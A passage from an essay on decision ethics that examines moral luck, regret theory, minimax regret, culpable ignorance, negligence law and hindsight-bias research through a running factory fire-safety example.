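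The philosopher Thomas Nagel's reply to Williams, also titled *Moral Luck*, offers several such cases. They conflict with a principle that most people find obvious when they hear it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle. The principle is that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things under their control. So we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in ways that neither could control.

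Nagel finds that people break this principle all the time, and he distinguishes four kinds of luck that affect their judgements:

- **Luck in results:** how one's actions turn out.
- **Luck in circumstances:** which situations one has to face. A man who became a concentration camp officer in Nazi Germany might have led a harmless life if he had moved to Argentina in 1930.
- **Luck in constitution:** what sort of person one is, for example whether one is envious by temperament.
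- **Luck in causes:** how earlier events determine what one does, which is the old problem of free will.

Luck in results matters most for hypothetical retrospection, because the branches that follow an option differ in what happens after the choice. One of Nagel's examples is a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If no child ever runs in front of him, he has little to blame himself for, but if his brakes fail and a child dies, he will blame himself for the death, even though his negligence was the same.

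Nagel then turns to large decisions under uncertainty and directly contradicts Rawls. He denies that some decision must always be available that would "make reproach unsuitable no matter how things turn out", though he admits that the idea is tempting. In 1825 the Decembrists persuaded Russian troops to join a revolt against the tsar. If they had won and set up a constitutional government, they would be heroes. They lost, and Nagel holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishments that the troops suffered. He says much the same about the leaders of the American Revolution. If it had failed bloodily, it would still have been a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their compatriots. Nagel also thinks that some acts are too bad or too reckless for any result to make them right.

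But Nagel and Williams disagree about Gauguin. Nagel thinks that if success does not allow Gauguin to justify himself to others, then his strongest feelings about his choice need not be moral ones. Anyone could state a moral verdict before Gauguin's point of view changes, in the form "if this happens, he will have done that". For example, a mother remembers that she left the baby in the bath with the tap running. As she runs upstairs, she already knows that if the baby has drowned, she has done something awful, and that otherwise she has merely been careless.

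Nagel's view is therefore a more serious rival to Hansson's than Williams's is. Before she chooses, a decision-maker can work out Nagel's conditional verdicts for each branch, much as hypothetical retrospection requires. She cannot easily adopt the outlook of a person whom success has changed, as Williams's view would require.

### Careful and careless drivers

Suppose two drivers have had their brakes checked and are keeping to the speed limit, and one of them hits and kills a child who runs into the road. All four philosophers can agree about this case. By Rawls's and Hansson's standard, neither driver chose badly. Nagel blames neither of them, and driving carefully is not the sort of choice that Williams thought only success could justify.

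Now suppose that both drivers skipped the brake check to save an hour, and again only one of them meets a child. Neither can defend skipping the check. The empty road does not excuse the lucky driver, just as the absence of a fire does not excuse the factory owner who bought no alarm. Nagel agrees that both drivers were negligent but observes that people blame the unlucky one much more. The law is divided on whether the outcome should affect punishment. American courts generally punish murder more severely than attempted murder, but the Model Penal Code, an influential draft statute, sets the same punishment for some attempted and completed crimes.

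How much to blame the unlucky driver is an important question for a judge, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to have her brakes checked, because skipping the check fails both standards. The two standards permit different choices only when a person had good reasons and things went badly anyway. This may have happened to the Decembrists, and to the factory owner whose alarm saved four workers out of five.

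If the owner had to defend each option by its result, nearly every option would fail, because nearly every option has some branch that ends badly. The alarm fails in the branch where a worker dies, and doing nothing fails in the branch where five die. The sprinklers pass if there is a fire, but if there isn't, a worker in the main factory may die at a machine that the owner could have fitted with a guard for the same money. The owner would then have to fall back on maximin and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Hansson avoids this by letting him cite what could have happened in the other branches.

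### Why people blame the unlucky more

Anyone who thinks both careless drivers did equally wrong should be able to explain why people judge them so differently, both in psychologists' experiments and in ordinary life. One explanation is that people learn something about a person from the result. After an accident, the police inspect the car and find the neglected brakes, but nobody inspects the car of the driver who got home safely. Similarly, a gunman who hits his victim has shown that he was prepared to go through with it, whereas one who misses may have flinched. On this view, people would blame both drivers equally if they knew as much about one as about the other.

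This is plausible for onlookers, but it does not explain the case of the mother and the bath. Before she opens the door, she already knows how careless she was, and she learns nothing more about that by seeing whether the baby is alive or dead.

A better explanation is that the person whose carelessness does harm has more to answer for. Michael Zimmerman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a murderer is responsible for a death and a would-be murderer who misses is not, but that they can be equally blameworthy. The driver who killed a child owes the parents an apology and whatever amends he can make, while the other driver owes nobody anything similar. This also fits the mother, who would have far more to answer for if the baby had drowned, even though her mistake would have been the same. And it leaves room for agent-regret, since even a faultless driver may feel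 that the child's parents have a claim on him.

Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, denies that lucky or unlucky results affect what people deserve, and argues that moral responsibility includes a duty to find things out. If he is right, we can ask what Gauguin did before he left to find out whether he could paint, and what the Decembrists did to learn how many regiments would join them. Failure may draw attention to questions they should have asked, but they should have asked them even if they succeeded. In hypothetical retrospection, this duty makes "I didn't know" harder to use as a defence.

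### Being glad of a wrong choice

Wallace rejects Williams's conclusion in a different way. He accepts that a successful Gauguin could not wish he had stayed with his family, but denies that this justifies his leaving them.

Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, distinguishes two attitudes to the past. In *all-in regret*, a person wishes on balance that things had gone otherwise and would change them if she could. In *affirmation*, she would not have them otherwise. She cannot take both attitudes to the same thing at once. His main example comes from Derek Parfit. A teenage girl decides to have a child when she is much too young to look after it properly. There were strong reasons against this, and Wallace thinks she ought not to have done it. Years later she loves her child, who would not exist if she had waited, so she can't wish she had waited, even though her love does not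 make the decision a good one.

A review of Wallace's book *The View From Here* (2014) in the journal *Philosophy in Review* gives another example, in which someone commits a serious crime and later says that prison was the best thing that ever happened to him. He may be right, but his victim would not accept that as a defence of the crime.

Carla Bagnoli and Véronique Munoz-Dardé think this misreads Williams. They deny that he argued from what Gauguin can or cannot regret to whether Gauguin was justified. On Bagnoli's reading, Gauguin's artistic projects gave him good reasons to leave, and he lacks regret because he was justified. Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, objects that if Gauguin's reasons were already good enough when he left, he was justified whether or not he went on to paint well, whereas Williams insists that the justification depends on his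 success.

On Wallace's own theory, a person who affirms something is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees would then be committed, by affirming her children, to affirming the war that brought her grandparents together. Wallace accepts this strange result and calls it a modest form of nihilism. The reviewer of *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is surprised by how little he does to defend the step that leads to it. The reviewer also complains that Wallace's Gauguin ends up with two overall verdicts, one affirming his choice and the other condemning it, and no way of knowing what to feel.

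These are problems for a theory of what people should feel about their past. But the young mother's case is enough to support separating gladness from justification, without having to affirm wars. A person who uses hypothetical retrospection therefore shouldn't ask whether she would be content in each future. A government might flood a valley for a reservoir and evict the villagers without consulting them. Fifty years later, a city depends on the water and the people born there cannot wish the reservoir away, but the government still has to explain why it didn't consult the villagers.

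### What each side has to accept

Someone who judges choices by the reasons available at the time has to say that the drunk driver who got home safely chose as badly as the one who killed a pedestrian. She may also have to tell a grieving family that the decision that led to their relative's death was right. And she can't make an exception for gambles that happened to enrich the world, such as Gauguin's.

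Nagel raises a further difficulty if she holds this view because of the Control Principle. Even if she agrees with Adam Smith that praise and blame ultimately belong to a person's intentions, people do not fully control their intentions either, since these depend on temperament and circumstances. Nagel thinks that if we keep subtracting whatever a person does not control, almost nothing will be left to judge, and he knows of no solution.

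Hansson's method doesn't need a solution to this puzzle, however. The puzzle is mostly about how much praise or blame a person deserves, while the decision-maker wants to know which option she may choose. She can leave the actual result out of her judgement because it hasn't happened yet.

On Williams's view, the standard for choices like Gauguin's cannot guide anyone who is still choosing. Two painters could leave their families for identical reasons, and only the one who succeeded would turn out to have been justified. Williams also accepted that success would justify Gauguin's choice only to Gauguin himself. His family could still complain, and would be entitled to reject any defence he offered. This is a serious limitation if one wants a standard for imposing risks on others, because the decision-maker owes a defence to the people who bear the risk.

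## Telling a bad decision from a regretted outcome

Hansson rejects predicted regret as a guide to what one should do, although he starts from the everyday warning "you'll regret it". Suppose a woman declines to invest her savings in a high-risk company, and six months later the company has made its shareholders rich. She may well regret her decision, but she can also see that it was right, because nothing she knew at the time showed that the company would do so well.

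In a 1998 article, the philosopher Michael Weber distinguished two kinds of regret that are mixed up in cases like this. *Outcome regret* is about how things turned out. A person has *decision regret* only if she can look back and think that she had a reason at the time to choose differently. The woman who declined the shares has outcome regret but no ground for decision regret. A man who bought them on a stranger's tip and got rich has no outcome regret, but he should admit that he chose badly. Hansson wants a person looking back from an imagined future to consider only decision regret.

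A bad decision and a regretted outcome are easy to confuse because "I should have chosen differently" can express either. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Meaning of "Darn it!"*, illustrate this with a game. A bookmaker picks a number of white balls at random, then fills an urn with a million balls, that many white and the rest black. A player wins a dollar if she draws a white ball. Beforehand, the game is worth 50 cents to her, the same as a fair coin toss that pays a dollar if she wins. She chooses the urn over the coin and draws a black ball.

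Although she has seen only one ball out of a million, she should now be about 75 per cent confident that most of the balls were black, and value the game at only 33 cents. Given what she knows now, she is right to say that she should have chosen the coin. Bovens and Rabinowicz call this *action regret*, one of several kinds of regret they list. It is not decision regret in Weber's sense, since nothing she knew before the draw favoured the coin. The factory owner may feel something similar after a fire, because the fire is some evidence that the building was more dangerous than he had thought.

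### Choices that are bound to bring regret

Hansson cites Lloyd Humberstone (1980) and Paul Weirich (1981), who argued in different ways that it can be rational to make a choice one is certain to regret. If they are right, predicted regret is not a good guide to decisions. *On the Cable Guy Paradox* (Restall, 2006) retells Humberstone's example of a man who bets on a horse in the Melbourne Cup. He will regret having bet if the horse loses, and regret not having bet more if it wins. Either way he will regret staking that particular sum, although the bet may have been sensible.

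Restall is not sure that the example is completely convincing. One can object that the two regrets conflict, so the man is not bound to prefer any single other bet. But the same is true of a more serious case that goes back to the philosopher Donald Regan, whom Schroeder cites in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper* (2019). In the best-known version, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers think each shaft equally likely and have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the right shaft, all ten miners live. If they block the wrong one, all ten drown, and if they block neither, one drowns.

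The rescuers should block neither shaft, because that saves nine miners for certain, while blocking one at random saves five on average. They know they will later learn where the miners were and wish they had blocked that shaft, but they can still defend their choice to the family of the miner who drowned.

The philosopher Alan Hájek described a case with only one other option to regret. A cable technician will arrive some time between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and two people bet on whether he will come before or after noon. The chances are equal. But anyone who bets on the morning knows that at least a little time will pass after 8 o'clock before he arrives, and that the afternoon will then be the better bet. She is certain to wish, if only for a few minutes, that she had bet on the afternoon. Hájek used the case to argue against the principle that a person should not choose an option if she is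 certain that her rational future self will prefer the other. Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, also conclude that the principle is false. Restall agrees but doubts that the case proves it, since the bettor might go out and come home after 4 o'clock without ever learning when the technician came.

Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, discusses a narrower rule, on which a decision is irrational if merely learning that one has made it would immediately make it rational to regret not having decided otherwise. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if he expected the player to leave a second, transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A player who decides to take only the closed box immediately sees that she is leaving a thousand dollars behind,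 so the rule favours taking both. But Pruss points out that in other predictor cases people have regrets whatever they choose, for instance if the predictor always puts the money in the box he expects the player to leave.

Hansson describes Richard Jeffrey's test of *ratifiability* as a kind of hypothetical retrospection about probabilities. An option passes if a person who had decided on it, and treated that decision as evidence, would still rate it at least as highly as the others. The test makes a difference only when a choice is itself evidence about the world, as it is when somebody has predicted the choice. It makes no difference in the factory owner's case, because deciding to buy an alarm gives him no new evidence about whether there will be a fire.

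### Minimising the largest regret

Since people often can't avoid regret, some decision theorists have tried to minimise it. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the *minimax regret* rule in 1951. The decision-maker lists the possible states of the world, such as "fire" and "no fire". An option's regret in a state is the difference between its result and the best result any option could have given in that state. The decision-maker then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The rescuers in Regan's case would block neither shaft, because the largest regret for that option is one death, compared with ten for blocking either shaft.

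Minimax regret, like maximin, is for cautious people and needs no probabilities, but the two rules can disagree. Hansson gives an example with three ways of storing nuclear waste. The first scores −1 if the rock stays stable, −100 in a geological catastrophe and −100 if people dig into the store. The second scores 0 in stable rock but is disastrous otherwise. The third scores −20, −50 and −110 in the same three cases. Maximin selects the first method because −100 is the least bad of the worst results. Minimax regret selects the third because it scores within 20 points of the best method in every case, while the first falls 50 points short in a geological catastrophe.

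The factory owner's choices from the fire-safety example give these regrets, in thousands of euros:

| Option | Regret if there is no fire | Regret if there is a fire | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 49,600 | 49,600 |
| Alarm | 20 | 9,620 | 9,620 |
| Sprinklers | 400 | 0 | 400 |

If there is no fire, doing nothing is best, so the regret from choosing the sprinklers is their full price. If there is a fire, the sprinklers are best, with a loss of 400, and the alarm's regret is 10,020 − 400 = 9,620. Minimax regret therefore selects the sprinklers.

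It would also select the sprinklers if the chance of fire were one in a billion, because the table doesn't include the probability. Ignoring the probability makes sense only for someone who has no idea how likely a fire is. The owner does have an estimate, and he needs it to explain to the workers in his main factory why he did or didn't spend 400,000 euros on sprinklers instead of guards for their machines.

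### Regret theory

A later approach, now called *regret theory*, includes probabilities. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in an article of the same year, developed it to explain why people do not always choose as expected utility theory requires. Bell thought that mental shortcuts did not fully explain this. In his view, describing an outcome only in terms of money leaves out the fact that a person may also learn that another option would have been better. As Hansson explains, Bell gives an outcome the utility u(x, y), where x is what the person receives and y is how that compares with the most she could have received from another option.

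In a common form of the theory for two options, A and B, the person looks at each state in turn and takes the difference between their utilities, a − b. She prefers A if this sum is above zero:

p₁Q(a₁ − b₁) + p₂Q(a₂ − b₂) + … + pₙQ(aₙ − bₙ)

The p's are the probabilities of the states, and Q determines how much a difference counts. A difference in B's favour counts against A as much as an equal difference in A's favour counts for it. If Q returns the difference unchanged, the sum is A's expected utility minus B's, and regret theory gives the same answer as expected utility. Regret theory makes its distinctive predictions when Q is *convex* for positive differences, so that one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total. A simple way to achieve this is to square each difference and keep its sign.

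In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described the most famous choices that the theory can explain. A person first chooses between one million euros for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and try for the five million in the second. Expected utility theory does not allow this combination, whatever the two sums are worth to the person, because in both choices trying for the five million means giving up a 1 per cent chance of one million for a 10 per cent chance of getting five million instead of one.

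Suppose one million is worth 1 to her and five million is worth 1.2. The riskier option then has the higher expected utility in both choices, by 0.01. If we instead square each difference in value and multiply it by its probability, the certain million's advantage in the first choice is 1² × 0.01 = 0.01 and the gamble's is 0.2² × 0.1 = 0.004, so she takes the certain million. In the second choice, if the lotteries are separate draws, the smaller prize's advantage is 0.099 and the larger prize's is about 0.129, so she tries for the five million. The theory thus predicts both popular choices. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, found that the regret part of their own model also has to be convex to fit such choices.

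Someone who turned down a certain million and ends up with nothing will find it hard to forgive herself, but if she loses in the second choice she has less to regret, because she would probably have got nothing from the other lottery either. Hansson adds that regret theory can explain why the same person both gambles and buys insurance, because it would be awful to see a horse win at long odds after deciding not to back it, or one's house burn down after deciding not to insure it.

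Savage drew the opposite lesson from Allais's example. The economist Peter Hammond recounts that Savage's own first preferences broke one of the axioms of expected utility. Savage saw this as a mistake to correct, and thought such results show only that people need to get better at making decisions. The psychologist Amos Tversky had a different worry: if theorists can add regret to an outcome whenever people break these axioms, nothing could refute their theory. Regret theory limits this problem by fixing in advance which comparison produces the regret.

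The factory owner's choice depends on Q. With a 1 per cent chance of fire, the alarm is 380 thousand euros better than the sprinklers with a probability of 0.99, and the sprinklers are 9,620 thousand better with a probability of 0.01. Weighted by probability, the plain differences are 376 for the alarm and 96 for the sprinklers, which favours the alarm, as under expected utility. The weighted squared differences are about 143,000 for the alarm and 925,000 for the sprinklers, which favours the sprinklers. Raising the differences to any power above about 1.4 also favours the sprinklers. But if the chance of fire is below about 0.16 per cent, even squaring favours the alarm.

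### Why the owner can still defend the alarm

The figure of 9,620 measures how much the owner would prefer to have bought sprinklers if he knew there was going to be a fire. It is the table's 10 million euros for the worker's death, less the 380,000 euros he saved. This is outcome regret, and it may be terrible. Decision regret would require a reason to choose sprinklers that he already had when he bought the alarm. He had none, because he spent the savings on machine guards, which he could expect to save more lives than sprinklers would. He can therefore defend his choice after the fire, however strongly he wishes he had bought sprinklers.

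A regret theorist could reply that the owner's anguish is a real harm and belongs in the calculation. This is fair when a person decides only for herself. A cautious investor may reasonably pay something to avoid years of regret. The reply is much less convincing when other people bear the danger. If the owner bought sprinklers to spare himself remorse, although the guards would have protected more workers, he would be putting his own peace of mind ahead of their lives.

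How much regret a person feels also depends on what she finds out. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) extends regret theory to situations in which several people's choices affect each other. In its model, a player's regret is the gap between what he gets and what he believes he would have got by choosing differently, so it depends on what he learns at the end. An owner could reduce this kind of regret by selling the building and never asking what became of it, but his decision would be no easier to defend to the workers.

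Some philosophers think that predicted regret deserves weight. Wilkinson, in *Regret Aversion*, argues that it is plausibly rational to want to choose an option that is more likely to turn out better than the others. This differs from minimising the largest regret. Doing nothing is 99 per cent likely to turn out better for the factory owner than buying an alarm, so on its own this concern would leave five people unprotected. Avoiding that result would require giving more weight to large differences, or treating the concern as one reason among several. Schroeder gives regret a role in major life decisions, through the stories by which people understand themselves. That might help someone decide whether to have children or change careers, but it would not help the owner answer a worker who asks why there are no sprinklers.

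### Irrelevant options and circular choices

An awkward feature of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options ranks first. Suppose a fireworks company offers the factory owner 10 million euros, in advance, to store its stock in the building. If there is a fire, 200 people will die. Counting each death as a loss of 10 million euros, the offer has an expected loss of 10 million euros, far more than any other option, and the owner does not intend to accept it.

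The offer nevertheless changes the regrets. If there is no fire, accepting it would have been the best choice, so the owner must now compare every other option with a gain of 10 million euros. The largest regret becomes 10.4 million euros for the sprinklers and 10.02 million for the alarm. It remains 49.6 million for doing nothing, and is almost two billion for the offer. Minimax regret now selects the alarm instead of the sprinklers, although the owner has learned nothing new about fires, alarms or sprinklers.

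Regret theory has a different problem, which is that its preferences can go round in a circle. Consider three tickets for a draw in which each colour is equally likely to come up:

| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0 | €100 | €200 |
| B | €100 | €200 | €0 |
| C | €200 | €0 | €100 |

B pays 100 euros more than A on red and on white, and A pays 200 more than B on blue. If utility equals money and the differences are squared, A beats B, because 200² is greater than 100² + 100². In the same way, B beats C and C beats A. A person with these preferences who owns B would pay a euro to exchange it for A, another to exchange A for C, and a third to exchange C for B. She would then have B again and three euros less.

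The regret theorist can answer that owning A when she could have had B is a different experience from owning A when she could have had C. If so, her preferences are not inconsistent, because she is comparing different things. That answer would also have to apply to hypothetical retrospection, where every judgement compares the chosen option with the others on the list. In the earlier example, adding the chance of a holiday in Hawaii made it hard to defend taking an apple.

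The apple example is harmless, however, because the person could reasonably have chosen the coin toss, and any sensible rule lets a new and better option displace an old one. The fireworks offer is a better test. If the owner installs sprinklers and there is no fire, he can say that he turned down 10 million euros because accepting would have endangered 200 people, and nobody is entitled to complain that he refused. The offer therefore gives no reason to prefer the alarm. Hypothetical retrospection avoids the problem as long as the person using it does not count indefensible options as missed opportunities, but that person has to add this rule because Hansson's three principles do not include it.

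The tickets cause little trouble for hypothetical retrospection either. Each has the same chances of the same prizes, so a person could defend choosing any of them, and the method does not require her to rank the options she could defend. But if she looked back on all three exchanges together, she could not defend paying three euros to get back the ticket she started with.

A rescue case familiar to moral philosophers is harder. Suppose a passer-by can run into a burning house to save a child, at great risk to her own life. She may go in or stay outside. Now suppose there are two children, and she could save both at no extra risk. She may save both, and she may still stay outside, since going in is as dangerous as before, but she can no longer defend saving only one. So if she is unwilling to save both, her only acceptable option is to save neither, even though she could have defended saving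 one if the second child had not been there. Hypothetical retrospection allows this result because it only classifies options as acceptable or unacceptable. Anyone who finds the result absurd can say that she ought to prefer saving one child to saving none, even though saving only one is unacceptable, but that would add a ranking that Hansson's method does not contain.

### How well regret theory predicts choices

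Economists developed regret theory to describe behaviour, so it must also match what people actually do. Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng place it among several theories that arose because people in experiments kept violating expected utility. Early tests seemed to support it. But in 1993 Sugden, one of its inventors, and Chris Starmer found that *event-splitting* could explain a substantial part of this support. People give an event more weight when it is presented as two smaller events, even if the total probability is the same. Some choices that seemed to show regret may therefore have resulted from how the experimenters laid out the options.

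Asking people directly about their feelings has given mixed results. *Regret Aversion and Reason-Based Choice* reports on a 2006 study by Connolly and Butler, who used gambles for significant amounts of real money. The emotions people expected to feel helped predict which gambles they chose, but the regret they reported matched the patterns of an economic regret model only modestly. People may well care about regret without calculating it by the model's formula.

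Felt regret depends on more than the size of the loss. In a 1982 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about two investors who were each $1,200 worse off than if they had chosen differently. One had switched shares, while the other had considered switching but had not. Most participants thought the one who had switched would feel worse. Under both minimax regret and regret theory, the two investors would have the same regret because they lost the same amount.

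Minimax regret does not describe some other well-known choices. Daniel Ellsberg asked people to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to one on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Ellsberg noted that the regrets are identical in the two pairs of bets, so someone minimising regret would have no reason to treat the pairs differently.

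Bovens and Rabinowicz also warn about using regret to explain behaviour. Daniel Krähmer and Rebecca Stone had used it to explain why some people would take a sure 50 cents instead of a draw from the urn with a million balls. If such a person plays and loses, she regrets giving up the 50 cents. If she wins, she learns that the draw was worth about 67 cents, so the dollar makes her only 33 cents better off than she could have expected, and her joy is smaller than the regret she would have felt at losing. But if she compares her dollar with the 50 cents she gave up, her relief also comes to 50 cents, and this argument against playing no longer holds. Different pairings of these emotions can even make people seek uncertainty. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that such accounts may explain what people do, but deny that they give anyone a reason to do it.

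### Whether thinking about regret changes behaviour

Psychologists have studied the simpler question of whether anticipated regret predicts what people do, mostly in health care. Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey (2016), in *Anticipated regret and health behavior*, combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants. People who expected to regret not doing something, such as having a vaccination, were more likely to intend to do it and to do it, while those who expected to regret doing it were less likely to do either. Anticipated regret had an average correlation of 0.50 with intentions but only 0.29 with behaviour, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in what people did.

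A correlation does not show that thinking about regret causes the behaviour, because someone who already wants a flu vaccination will expect to regret missing it. In *Testing autonomous motivation as a mechanism of anticipated regret intervention techniques*, Baldwin, Rochefort and Rothman (2025) therefore ran a randomised trial with 263 students in Texas who had not yet had that season's flu vaccination. One group imagined catching flu that the vaccine would have prevented and wrote about why they might regret their decision. A second group answered six questions about regret, and a control group did neither. The following spring, the researchers asked the students whether they had been vaccinated.

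Neither regret exercise had a direct effect on the students' intentions or on whether they got vaccinated. Writing about regret increased *autonomous motivation*, the sense that vaccination was personally important and their own choice. Students with more of this motivation were more likely to get vaccinated, and the researchers calculated that the writing had a small indirect effect on vaccination through it. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the groups would be, because the researchers did not randomly assign motivation. They also recruited 55 fewer students than planned, so they could have missed a modest direct effect.

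Other trials have had mixed results. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effects of Anticipated Regret* tested videos about regret on just over 100 young Italian adults. Viewers' scores on a questionnaire about green behaviour were higher afterwards and at a later follow-up, while the control group's scores did not rise, though a questionnaire cannot show how people behaved. Baldwin and colleagues cite a pilot study in which questions about regret increased organ donor registrations. In studies of cancer screening, however, such questions had no direct effect, and their indirect effects depended on other factors, such as the strength of people's intentions.

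These exercises also ask people to imagine fewer outcomes than hypothetical retrospection does. The Texan students considered only the future in which they skipped the vaccine and caught a flu it would have prevented. Someone following Hansson's method would also have to imagine getting vaccinated and catching flu anyway, or skipping the vaccine and staying well. She might still conclude that she should get vaccinated, especially as the university offered the vaccine free. But she would reach that conclusion by comparing her reasons, and the same comparison could lead her to refuse a treatment she might later wish she had accepted.

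## Judging only by what could be known at the time

Someone who looks back from an imagined future knows how things turned out, but Hansson tells her to leave that knowledge out. She should ask "given what I then knew, what should I have done?" rather than "given what I now know, what should I have done?" This is the information constraint. It applies because she is looking back in order to make a decision today, and she can't use advice that depends on knowing which branch will follow.

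### What it means to have known something

The phrase "what I then knew" is ambiguous. Hansson sometimes refers to the information available at the time, but his summary of the method refers to what the decision-maker was justified in believing. Both can differ from what she actually believed.

Suppose three factory owners each estimate the chance of a fire at 0.04 per cent. Each spends 20,000 euros on machine guards instead of a fire alarm, because at that probability the guards would save slightly more lives on average. Faulty wiring then starts a fire in each factory, and each fire kills five workers.

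The first owner had guessed the figure, because none of his buildings had ever burned down. The second took it from insurers' records of thousands of similar buildings. The same records show that one building in fifty has bad wiring, which raises the chance of fire to 1 per cent. The second owner could have had an electrician check his building for 500 euros, but he never called one. The third owner used the records and called an electrician, but the fault was inside a wall, where no ordinary inspection would have found it.

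If only the owners' actual beliefs matter, all three can defend themselves. This is too lenient, because the less carefully a person forms her beliefs, the more she can excuse. If the beliefs must be justified, the guesser fails and the other two pass. The second owner knew only that his building was one of thousands, and 0.04 per cent was the right figure for such a building. But if the standard is what reasonable inquiry would have shown, only the owner who called the electrician passes. The second owner could have learned for 500 euros that the chance of fire was 1 per cent, which is too high for him to defend doing without an alarm.

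Philosophers call the second owner's condition *culpable ignorance*, meaning that he is at fault for not knowing. How much he had to find out depends on what the inquiry would cost and what it might change. If an electrician finds bad wiring, the owner buys the alarm, which then saves 0.04 lives on average. At 10 million euros per life, that is worth 400,000 euros, or 380,000 after paying for the alarm. If the wiring is good, he does without the alarm, as he would have done anyway. The chance of finding bad wiring is 1 in 50, so the inspection is worth 380,000 ÷ 50 = 7,600 euros to him. He can hardly defend refusing to pay 500 euros for it, but nobody could reasonably complain if he had turned down a survey costing 30,000.

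Reasonable inquiry seems the best standard for hypothetical retrospection, and it requires no change to Hansson's wording, because not investigating is also a choice. The owner could have listed "call an electrician" among his options and imagined having to defend rejecting it on the morning after a fire. This also identifies his mistake more precisely. He was not justified in settling for the evidence he had, even though that evidence justified not buying an alarm.

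### Foreseeability in negligence law

Courts face much the same question after real accidents. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) explain in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* that in American law, someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage. The court must judge the breach by what the defendant should have known before the accident, not by what anyone has learned since.

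"Should have known" covers more than what the defendant actually knew. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) uses the Model Penal Code's distinction between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows that she is taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person does not know about the risk but should have. An owner who had seen sparks coming from a socket and done nothing would be reckless, while the owner who never called an electrician looks merely negligent.

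The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). According to Feldman and Kim (2002), in *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, scholars of law and economics treat it as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to decide who was negligent. A defendant is liable for leaving out a precaution if

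B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. For the alarm, B is 20,000 euros and L is 40 million. If the chance of fire is 1 per cent, P × L is 400,000 euros, so an owner who does without the alarm is negligent. If it is 0.04 per cent, P × L is only 16,000 euros, and he is not.

Hand's formula is an expected utility calculation, so Hansson's objections about fairness and consent apply to it too. An owner who skips the inspection and never has a fire can't be sued for negligence, because he has caused no damage. Skipping it still counts against him in hypothetical retrospection, which is done before the decision. But jurors and people using Hansson's method face the same difficulty, because they must judge the decision as if they did not have a disaster in mind.

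### Whether people can ignore an outcome

One objection to the information constraint is that people cannot obey it. The classic evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). He gave Israeli students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes for each. He did not tell one group what had happened. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so three of these groups were given a false outcome. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

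Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34 per cent on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, reporting an outcome made it seem more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who read of a British victory thought it important that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats, while those who read of a Gurkha victory thought it mattered much less.

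Fischhoff had not asked these students to ignore the outcome, so their answers don't show that people can't obey the constraint. In a second experiment, he told 80 students what had happened and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 percentage points, close enough to the earlier 10.8 that the difference could be due to chance. When another class tried to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, the gain was 8.7 points.

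Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect, with a *d* of 0.60. (This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they combined all their comparisons, *d* was only 0.12. The atlas also lists a failed replication by Pinto from 2024, but its summary is worded so much like Seda's that the two may report the same data.

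So the size of the effect is uncertain, at least for brief accounts of events that mean little to the reader. Kamin and Rachlinski tested something closer to a real decision about safety. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to employ an operator through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood by raising the bridge if ice or loose boats threatened to block the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage. By Hand's formula, the city should pay for the operator only if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10 per cent a year.

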